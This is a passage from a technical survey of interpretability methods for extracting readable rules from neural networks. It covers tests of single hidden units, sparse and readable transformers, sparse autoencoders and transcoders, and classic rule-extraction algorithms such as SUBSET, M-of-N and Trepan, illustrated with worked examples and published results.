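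Bau and colleagues (2017) seem to have found the opposite in *Network Dissection*. The networks they studied apply the same unit at every position in an image, which gives a map of where the unit is active. They kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations and compared the regions where these occurred with regions that people had labelled with more than a thousand concepts. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the two regions' combined area. They then rotated the layer's activations, which loses no information, and found that fewer different concepts had a detector as the rotation increased.

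Both results can be right because they answer different questions. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the most extreme images share a visible feature, and the most extreme inputs along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Bau and colleagues asked whether one number corresponds to one concept from a fixed list. A number that mixes two concepts can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Together, the results suggest that the information belongs to the layer as a whole, but that its axes line up with nameable concepts more often than random directions do. They do not show that a typical unit is a good detector, and 4 per cent is a lenient standard. The fixed list can also make the second test too strict, because a unit that responds perfectly to a concept missing from the list counts as meaningless.

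The result of the comparison also depends on where the units are in the network. The units in the BERT study were coordinates of the embedding space. Like the residual stream, this space has no strongly privileged axes, so it is not surprising that the units did no better than random directions.

Architecture can push features towards the axes. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that take a graph as input, compute a list of numbers for each node and then pool the lists into one. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each position, so if two features share a position, the larger can hide the smaller. Features lined up more closely with single positions as the pooling became more like taking a maximum. The effect on feature overlap varied between architectures. In a cycle-detection task, the share of training runs with at least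 one pair of nearly parallel node features fell from 88 to 79 per cent in one architecture when max pooling replaced averaging, but only from 64 to 63 per cent in another.

### Retraining and looking for the same unit

If a unit stands for something important in the data, researchers might expect a second network trained on the same data to have a similar unit. The order of units is arbitrary, so they look for a match by running the same inputs through both networks and correlating the units' activations.

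*Convergent Learning* (Li et al., 2015) compared units across copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Some units had close partners in the other networks and others had none. Groups of units often covered the same subspace in two networks, even though the individual units differed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five versions of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 over 100 million tokens (words and word fragments). Only 1 to 5 per cent of the units had consistent counterparts, but most of these had a clear interpretation.

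The remaining 95 per cent or more may still have meaning, as the two exclusive-or networks built earlier show. All four of their hidden units have simple, exact meanings. But over the four possible inputs, no hidden unit in one network has a correlation above one third with any hidden unit in the other, so a search for matching units would find none. The networks do share a direction, since h1 − h2 in the first equals h1 + h2 in the second on every input, and a search over weighted sums of units would find it.

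A match also doesn't guarantee that a unit is useful. A unit that responds to a frequent token may appear in every network because the token is in all the data, whether or not the network relies on that unit. The share of matching units also depends on how high a correlation the researchers require.

In a related test, Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder and left the language model unchanged. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random starts. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those aligned with a single unit of the language model. With a million features, about 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those aligned with a unit. The units are thus among the things transcoders find most reliably. This shows that the units are real structure in one trained model, but not that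 retraining the model would produce the same units.

### Predicting activations from a description

A description of a unit based on some examples should also fit new ones. Bills and colleagues (2023) automated this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, passages marked with a unit's activations and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the unit's activations on other passages, and the score measured how well the guesses matched the real values. They scored descriptions for all 307,200 hidden units of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. A little over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3 per cent, scored 0.8 or more, and most scored poorly.

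A low score doesn't prove that a unit is meaningless, because the model that writes the description may miss the pattern, or the model that predicts activations from the description may misapply it. Later methods have tried to produce better descriptions. For example, Choi and colleagues (2024) generated 20 descriptions for each unit of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and kept the one that best helped a specially trained model predict the unit's activations.

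*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether each unit was active on all the texts that fitted its GPT-4 description and on no others, and whether changing the unit's activation affected how the model handled the described concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and changing the units they described had little or no effect on how the model handled those concepts.

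One reason for such errors is that a unit is usually inactive. Suppose a unit is active on 1 per cent of words, and its description is right for 90 per cent of the words on which the unit is active and 90 per cent of those on which it isn't. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive words would give the description a score of 90 per cent. But in 10,000 words of ordinary text, the description would correctly predict activity on 90 words and wrongly predict it on 990. The rule "if the description applies, then the unit is active" would therefore be wrong in eleven out of every twelve cases where the description applies.

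Shabalin and Piotrowski found a problem of this sort with 1,500 bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. For each bigram they picked the unit that best separated texts containing it from texts that didn't. The chosen units scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. But in the passage of ordinary web text that activated each unit most strongly, the unit was almost never responding to the right bigram. The best transcoder feature was responding to it in 75.6 per cent of cases. Units did better, at 20.1 per cent, in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many more units but uses only some of them for each token.

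Scores also need to be compared with those of a control network that has learned nothing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) includes such a control. The paper compares ordinary hidden units with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. One of its tests measures how accurately simple classifiers can predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations.

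| activations used | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| sparse autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| ordinary hidden units | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| hidden units of a model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The units score nearly as well as the autoencoder features, which supports treating units as meaningful. But the scores for units with random weights are not much lower, so most of the score can't be evidence of what the network learned in training. A random unit still responds to the words in its input, and sometimes that is enough to guess the sentiment.

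Descriptions of units may be more reliable in networks that are designed to be readable. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) examined a small model for computer code, trained so that most of its weights were zero. A language model proposed a meaning for each unit, then wrote passages that should activate it and others that shouldn't. Its predictions were right 75 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time if the two kinds of passage were equally common, so many descriptions need correction even in this favourable case.

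### Removing the unit

All the tests so far show what a unit responds to. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words. To find out whether it does, researchers remove the unit (called ablation) and see what changes.

Removing a unit means replacing its activation with a constant, and the choice of constant matters. Zero is simple, but it could disrupt later layers even if the unit carries almost no information, as when its activation is always near 5. Many researchers therefore use the unit's average activation over a data set, which removes information about the current input but keeps the activation at its usual level.

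If removing a unit changes nothing, another unit may be doing the same job. Suppose the first exclusive-or network has an exact copy of h1, and its output unit fires if h1 plus the copy minus 2h2 exceeds 0.5. The network still computes exclusive-or, even if we remove either h1 or the copy, but if we remove both, the output unit never fires. From testing one unit at a time, we would conclude that neither matters.

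If removing a unit changes the network's answers, the unit matters, but its description may still be wrong. Removing the mixed unit u1, for example, would harm any task that depends on a or b. A better test is to predict the particular change the description implies, then check that it occurs and that other answers stay the same. Setting a unit to a value it never normally takes needs extra caution, since the network may then respond through a pathway it doesn't ordinarily use.

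*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a specific prediction. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One unit in layer 23 had the automatically generated description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. They multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most questions, changing this unit alone switched the model's preferred answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. The model still identified the state but no longer took the last step to the capital.

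### The case for single units

Results like this one have led some researchers to argue that the field gave up on single units too early. Arora and colleagues tested how many of the roughly 459,000 hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, are needed to choose a verb that agrees with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They estimated each unit's contribution to the choice, kept the units with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average values. The rest of the model, including the attention layers that move information between words, ran as usual. About 200 units were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. When the researchers set only those units to their averages, the preference almost disappeared.

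Earlier comparisons made units look worse than this, partly because many treated a hidden layer's outputs to the residual stream as its units. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, whose axes are privileged, and obtained circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating contributions, they matched the size of circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

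Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders for models of various sizes and found that many features were close copies of single units. These features were rare in the early layers but typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in the later layers. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 units in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that matched those units, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. The other features they tested had no strong effect.

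These results show that a small number of units can account for a behaviour, but not that a person can name those units. For the Dallas question, the automatic method selected 257 units, from which Arora and colleagues picked by hand 23 (9 per cent) with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted the 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's preferred answer for five of the six groups, which strongly supports the names of those five. The other 234 units were left unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

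Even where units matter, it may be more natural to describe a group of them than each one alone. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found that language models represent concepts by adding up groups of units, and that the same units help represent several concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a case in which Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". The model had no single unit for the colour in the layer they examined. Three polysemantic units were active together, and the transcoder combined a few units into a clean "red" feature. A rule about the combination of the three could be right even though a rule about any one of them would have been wrong much of the time.

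### What different results allow a reader to conclude

The tests often disagree about the same unit, and the disagreement itself helps to decide what rule to write.

| result | reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The strongest activations share a meaning, but weaker ones don't. | A rule from high activation to the concept may hold above some cut-off. The converse will miss many cases. |
| Random directions give equally convincing examples. | The layer may represent the concept, but there is no reason to write the rule about this unit. |
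| The unit has a clear meaning but no counterpart after retraining. | A rule can describe this network. It probably won't carry over to another one. |
| The description predicts activations well, but removal changes nothing. | The network may not use the unit, or others may do the same job. Removing several together can distinguish these cases. |
| Removal changes the answer, but no description predicts the activations. | The unit matters, but a readable rule probably needs a group of units or a weighted sum. |
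| The description works over the whole range and on new kinds of text, and removal has the predicted effect. | A rule about the single unit is worth writing. |

Based on the scores, the typical unit in Gemma 3 4B belongs in the first row, at least in the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. The layer-23 unit in Llama is closer to the last row, though changing its activation on 50 questions about capitals doesn't show what it does in other texts.

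## Choosing what the rules will be about

A rule about a unit that fails the tests won't be readable, so the rules have to be about something else. The four main options are to simplify the existing units, to train a new network whose units are readable from the start, to describe learned features instead of units, and to learn rules only from the network's answers.

### Simplifying the units

The smallest change is pruning, which keeps the network's design and removes parts it doesn't need. In *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, Huynh used a simple form that deletes the smallest input weights first and stops when accuracy on held-back examples falls below a chosen level. Each deleted weight makes a unit's rule easier to find because it reduces the number of possible input combinations. A unit with 20 two-valued inputs has about a million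 combinations, while a unit with five has only 32.

Pruning doesn't determine when a graded unit counts as firing. Huynh therefore added a term to the training error that falls as the hidden activations of different examples move farther apart. For a single unit, this pushes each activation away from the unit's average. If the average is 0.5, an activation of 0.6 moves up and one of 0.4 moves down. Many units end up with one cluster of activations near 0 and another near 1, so one cut-off per unit is enough to divide their activations into two ranges. Having fewer ranges per unit leaves fewer combinations across units. Four units have 16 combinations if each has two ranges, and 256 if each has four.

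Huynh compared training with and without the extra term on four public data sets, averaging 100 runs for each.

| data set | rules, ordinary training | rules, extra term | accuracy, ordinary training | accuracy, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wave shapes | 70 | 42 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| yeast proteins | 91 | 75 | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| nursery applications | 192 | 137 | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| DNA splice sites | 567 | 268 | 92.0% | 90.4% |

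The number of rules fell by 17 to 53 per cent with little loss of accuracy, but 268 rules are still more than most people would read. On a fifth data set, accuracy dropped as the extra term gained weight, and Huynh left that data set out of the comparison. The term also favours units that are on for half of the examples, because, summed over all pairs of examples, it rewards each unit's variance, which is greatest at that point. A unit that detects something rare contributes very little to the term.

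In *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, González (2017) tried similar changes on deeper networks. She trained them to reproduce logical formulas she had chosen, so that she could compare the extracted rules with those formulas. Removing connections and pushing activations to their extremes both helped significantly.

Neither change gives a unit a meaning. If a unit's activation is always near 0 or 1, "h1 fires" is a definite condition, but the inputs that make it fire may still have nothing in common that a person could name. Retraining also produces a different network, so someone who wants to describe a network already in use has to check that the simplified copy produces the same outputs, including the same mistakes.

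### Training a network to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pruned throughout training instead of at the end. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit in such a model reads from and writes to only a few positions in the residual stream, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many units.

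They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations of a program. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One hidden unit is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find where the string opened, then copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The rules about single units are readable in this case, and merging them gives "if the string opened with a double mark, close it with a double mark".

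Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

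Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of equal ability. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

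A small circuit covers one task, and its parts may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions that hold over all the text a model was trained to handle. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short test to identify those places. Suppose removing a weight raises the average prediction error by 0.004. The test passes only if restoring the weight where the test applies undoes at least 0.003 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else instead undoes at most 0.001. The test must also apply to no more than half of the text.

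| model | weights that pass on the original text | weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse model trained on short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| dense model of the same design | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models share a design, so the difference between 9.6 and 1.5 per cent is good evidence that sparsity helps. In each of the four models, most of the apparent successes fail on new text, and at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

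Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, changed the units instead of the number of weights. Each layer of hidden units computes pairs of numbers A and B between 0 and 1, then passes on A × B, which works as "A and B", and A × (1 − B), which works as "A and not B". If A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, the layer passes on 0.18 and 0.72.

This reading requires A and B to stay close to 0 or 1. Oskin's training therefore included a penalty of v(1 − v) on each such number v, which is zero when v is 0 or 1 and greatest when v is 0.5. Weighting this penalty too heavily ruined the model, because a number stuck at 1 for every input also has a penalty of zero and is easier to learn than a useful detector. Only 2 per cent of the numbers in the hidden layers still switched decisively with the input. Oskin fixed this with a second penalty on numbers that hardly vary. Rare detectors are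 still possible, since a number that is 1 for just 1 per cent of words varies enough to avoid the second penalty. In the best model, 78 per cent of the numbers were decisive and depended on the input.

Decisive units were easier to obtain than nameable ones. When Oskin decoded what the units write to the residual stream, only 38.7 per cent of the results matched a recognisable category of words. The logical reading is also approximate for most units, because the best model blends each logical operation with an ordinary nonlinear function. The logical part's share of the blend averaged 0.81 and exceeded 0.9 in only about a fifth of the units. Oskin reports that this 125-million-parameter model predicts text as well as a conventional one, but each result comes from a single training run.

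*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* aims to read exact rules from networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose units clip their sums to between 0 and 1. In a logic that allows degrees of truth, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1) and "x or y" is min(1, x + y). A unit with inputs x and y can compute either one, given a suitable threshold. Inputs of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, give 0.3 for "and" and 1 for "or". If every unit has one of these forms, the network is itself a formula, so its fidelity is perfect by definition.

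Training accurate networks under this restriction is difficult. The paper compares three ways of forcing the weights to whole numbers on six small data sets, and the best average accuracy on each was between 60.0 and 71.4 per cent. Only one formula needed no approximation. It came from an artificial benchmark called MONK-3, reads "not (body shape or jacket colour)", and is 97.2 per cent accurate, although the paper doesn't specify which shape and which colour. The same method averaged 71.4 per cent on that benchmark, so this was an unusually good run. The paper also presents a formula for heart disease with 85 per cent accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its main results, where the method behind that formula had an accuracy of 60.0 per cent with no variation over ten runs.

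Training a new network to be readable does not make existing networks easier to understand. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to address this with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with translators that convert each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the "which mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with four layers.

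### Replacing units with learned features

In an already trained network, the readable properties may be patterns across many units. Researchers usually look for these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features.

Let x be the list of activations in one layer for one input. The encoder computes a strength for each feature i by taking a weighted sum of the activations, adding a constant and applying a ReLU:

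fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each feature also has a direction dᵢ in the space of activations, and the collection of directions is the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths, plus a fixed starting point c, to get a reconstruction:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers over many inputs to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

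loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The penalty discourages using many features at once, and a larger λ discourages it more. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |dᵢ|, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features.

The colour example from earlier can serve as a dictionary: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same directions as its weights, with b = −0.1 for each feature and c = 0, and let λ be 0.2. For the activations x = (1, 0.1), the sum for red is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The sums for green and blue are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. The reconstruction is 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0), which misses x by 0.1 in both positions. Two alternatives would come closer to x but have a higher loss:

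| features used | squared error | penalty | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 red | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| 1 red | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 1.058 red and 0.115 green | 0 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

The autoencoder thus describes the input as red and drops the 0.1 in the second position, which could be noise or a trace of green. It also understates red, an effect called shrinkage. Later designs avoid shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, commonly with k between 32 and 150. Other designs learn a separate threshold for each feature. But Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better results when researchers use the features.

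An autoencoder helps with rule extraction because a condition such as "the red feature is active" can stand for a weighted sum of units. But it describes the activations at one place and leaves out the computation that produced them. Transcoders are better suited to merging rules because they imitate the layer's computation and can replace it.

Templeton and colleagues showed in May 2024 that the method works on a large commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. One feature was active for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

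Features are more readable than units, but how much more depends on the test. In the comparisons described earlier, transcoder features were far better than units at picking out particular word pairs, but autoencoder features were only slightly better than units at predicting general properties such as sentiment, where many units can each provide part of the answer.

### Problems with learned features

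Every dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35 per cent could lie outside any rule about their features. Adding features doesn't automatically help. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

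The features also depend on how many the dictionary can hold. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. This split is useful, but other splits only separate one word from another. The number of rules therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

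A related problem, absorption, creates exceptions to the rules. Suppose that the activations for the word "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. A dictionary with both directions needs two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary that replaces the word's direction with the combined one can describe "short" with a single feature at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training penalises total strength, so it favours the second. The "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "short". The rule "if the feature is active, the word starts with S" still holds, but its converse fails for every word whose own feature has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction.

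Two training runs on the same activations can also produce different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when only the random start changes. Frequent, clear features tend to recur more reliably than rare ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar instability when they retrained transcoders, and the share of features that recurred fell sharply as the dictionary grew. Two careful researchers could therefore extract different sets of rules from the same network, even if both sets reconstruct its activations well.

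Barez and colleagues connect this instability to overlap between a dictionary's directions. A dictionary is recoverable in principle if its directions are close to perpendicular, but when they overlap strongly, different sparse combinations can produce the same activations. They recommend treating the features as one valid approximation rather than as the true contents of the network. Some researchers have started to change the network to fit the method. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work by Miller and colleagues that trains a language model and its autoencoder together under a constraint that keeps the directions perpendicular. This makes the features much easier to recover but alters the model.

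Gao and colleagues raise a different objection, that a circuit built from learned features may look simple because the features hide complicated computations, so the description partly reflects the chosen abstraction. If the concept of interest is known beforehand, a dictionary may be unnecessary. A probe, which is a weighted sum of units fitted to labelled examples of the concept, finds it more directly, but can find only concepts that somebody has labelled.

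### Learning rules from the network's answers

The last option avoids all questions about units and features. The best-known pedagogical method is Craven and Shavlik's Trepan, which grows a decision tree from the top down. Fewer training examples reach the lower branches of a tree, so an ordinary tree learner soon has to choose its tests using only a handful of examples. Trepan avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests above a branch and running the network on them. It extends the tree first where doing so could raise fidelity most. Its tests can have the M-of-N form, which keeps the tree small.

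Trepan doesn't use hidden units, so it works equally well when they are highly polysemantic, and its rules don't need merging.

Trepan can never show how the network reaches its answers. The two exclusive-or networks built earlier give the same answers to all four inputs, so Trepan would learn equally good rules for both, although their hidden units compute different things. More queries don't solve this, because the two sums of ReLUs shown earlier are equal for every input, and no set of queries could distinguish them.

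Querying can also miss behaviour that inspecting the network would reveal. Suppose a network with 30 two-valued inputs makes an exception for a single combination. A million random queries would have about a one in a thousand chance of including it. The bracket-counting circuit is a more realistic example. Querying that model with short lists would yield a correct rule about nesting but no hint that the model fails on long ones. Gao and colleagues knew where to look for the failure because they knew the circuit takes an average.

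### Which choice fits which purpose

| rules about | requires | main cost | leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| simplified units | retraining the network | some answers may change | what the units mean |
| units of a readable network | training a new network | computing, accuracy or size | every existing network |
| learned features | the activations and a second network | a large dictionary that varies between runs | whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
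| inputs only | permission to query the network | many queries | how the network reaches its answers |

For a small classifier that can be retrained, pruning and two-valued activations are a sensible start, since they take little work and shorten the extracted rules. If people only need to know how the classifier handles ordinary cases, a decision tree trained on its outputs is simpler still. A formula exactly equivalent to the network makes sense when exactness matters more than accuracy, and current evidence supports it only for very small problems.

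Readable language models are most useful for research, because researchers can find a complete mechanism in one and then look for it in ordinary models. For a language model already in use, learned features are the most general choice, but if a single unit passes the tests, a rule about that unit is better because it doesn't depend on the particular dictionary that training produced. A rule set can include both features and units. A feature of an autoencoder or transcoder is computed like any other ReLU unit, from a weighted sum and a threshold, so the methods for turning a unit's weights into conditions also apply to features.

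## Writing the rule for a single unit

To turn a hidden unit's weights into a readable rule, we need to find the combinations of inputs that push the weighted sum past the threshold, and there can be a great many of these combinations.

### Searching for sets of inputs

The most direct method searches sets of inputs and keeps those whose weights guarantee that the unit fires, whatever the values of the other inputs. Towell and Shavlik call this method SUBSET and trace it to work by Saito and Nakano in 1988 and by Fu in 1991. SUBSET tries single inputs first, then pairs, then larger sets, and finally discards any rule that only adds conditions to a shorter one.

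Suppose that inputs B, C and D each have a weight of 1, E has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 1.5. The SUBSET search finds four rules. The unit fires if B, C and D are all on, or if any two of them are on and E is off. Together, these rules are equivalent to a single rule that at least three of the conditions "B", "C", "D" and "not E" must hold. SUBSET doesn't combine them, so the reader sees four separate rules.

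Towell and Shavlik's version of SUBSET handles positive and negative weights separately. For Craven and Shavlik's unit from earlier, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9, it first searches for positive weights that add up to more than 9, such as those of x1 and x2, which sum to 10. It then searches for negative weights large enough to cancel the surplus of 1. The weight of x5 is large enough, so the rule is "x1 and x2 and not x5". The set x1, x2 and x3 has a surplus of 5, which x5 can't cancel, so that rule needs no condition on x5.

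The number of possible sets doubles with each extra input, and one of the networks Towell and Shavlik studied had 228 inputs. Saito and Nakano limited the search by capping the number of conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik objected that some problems need long rules, and estimated that the lowest safe cap for one of their problems could still require considering more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules instead, which sacrificed some accuracy.

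Faster searching wouldn't solve the problem, because the complete set of rules may be enormous. Consider a unit that fires when at least 5 of its 9 inputs are on. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, define such a function as the disjunction of all conjunctions of exactly five inputs. There are 9!/(5! × 4!) = 126 of these, and none is redundant, because each is the only one that covers the case where only its five inputs are on. A unit that needs at least 10 of its 20 inputs on has 184,756 conjunctions. A single M-of-N rule can describe each of these units.

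### Grouping inputs by weight

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), proposed an algorithm that looks for M-of-N rules directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so that only the number of them that are on matters. Their example is a unit Z with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. A, C and F have weights close to 6.1, and the other four have weights close to 1.1. The algorithm has six steps:

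1. Group similar weights by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, until no two are closer than 0.25. This leaves one group of three and one of four.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Delete any group that makes no difference to whether the unit fires.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write the result as a weighted rule: "if 6.1 times the number of A, C and F that are on exceeds 10.9, then Z fires".
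6. Remove the weights and the threshold where possible: "if at least 2 of A, C and F are on, then Z fires".

Step 3 depends on a small calculation.

| how many of A, C and F are on | sum with the other four off | sum with the other four on | Z fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | no |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | no |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | yes |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | yes |

The four small weights never change the answer, so the algorithm can safely delete them. But the margin is narrow. If the threshold were 10.4, one large weight and all four small ones would be enough, and Z would need a second rule.

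Few real units are this tidy, so the algorithm also uses a less strict test. It runs the training examples through the network and sets each group's contribution to zero in turn. If zeroing a group never changes whether the unit is on or off, the algorithm drops that group from the rule. The resulting rule fits the training examples but may fail on an input unlike any of them.

Averaging can also change what a unit does. Suppose two inputs have weights of 1.0 and 1.2 and the threshold is 1.15. Only the second input can fire the unit alone. After averaging, both weights are 1.1 and neither can. Retraining the threshold in step 4 can reduce the damage but can't undo it here, because two inputs with equal weights have the same effect at any threshold.

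When two groups matter, step 6 may produce several rules. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with a threshold of 10 and two groups of inputs, four with a weight of 5.1 each and three with a weight of 3.5 each. The unit fires if at least two inputs in the first group are on, if one in the first and two in the second are on, or if all three in the second are on. Written as plain conjunctions, these three rules would become 19 (6 + 12 + 1). If removing the weights would take more than five rules, the algorithm leaves the weighted rule as it is. Its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of connections to a unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially.

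### Networks that start as rules

Towell and Shavlik applied the algorithm only to networks built with KBANN, a method that turns rules a person has already written into a network. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection with a large weight. For "A if B and C", weights of 4 and a threshold of 6 would work, since A then needs both B and C. If a conclusion has several alternative rules, KBANN adds a unit for each one. It also adds connections with small weights to other inputs, in case the rules left something out. The network starts out giving exactly the same answers as the rules, and training on examples then corrects it.

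The extraction method assumes that training doesn't significantly shift the meaning of the units, so a unit that began as "B" can keep that label. It also assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, with an activation near 1 or 0. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that both assumptions held. This is plausible for a network built by KBANN, because its units start with names and large weights, and training only has to adjust those weights. But in 1993 they cited work by Sutton suggesting that the meanings may not always be stable.

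### Promoters and splice junctions

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology, using imperfect rules from textbooks or research papers. In the first, the network has to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the expression of a gene begins. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 bases long. The original rules rejected all 106, so they were right half the time. In the second, the network has to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out when making a protein. The data were 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples, and the original rules classified 61 per cent correctly.

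They repeatedly split the data into ten parts and tested on the part they held back. On both problems, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's. In the 1993 tests on promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly better than rules from three methods that use no network. On splice junctions, C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, did about as well as the network and its M-of-N rules, so training a network first did not improve accuracy there.

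In the 1991 tests, the extracted promoter rules were more accurate than the network. Towell and Shavlik suggested that extraction removes details the network had fitted to its training examples. Changes to training that reduced this overfitting improved the networks and left the rules much the same, which supports their explanation.

The 1993 paper also measured fidelity, on the training examples:

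| problem and method | agreement overall | when the network was right | when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The overall figure can't be 99 per cent if it averages 98 and 10, so at least one number in the last row must be slightly off.) The last column matters most to someone who wants to know how the network goes wrong. The M-of-N rules reproduced few of the network's mistakes, although it probably made few on its training examples. Rules can therefore have high overall fidelity and still describe the network's errors poorly.

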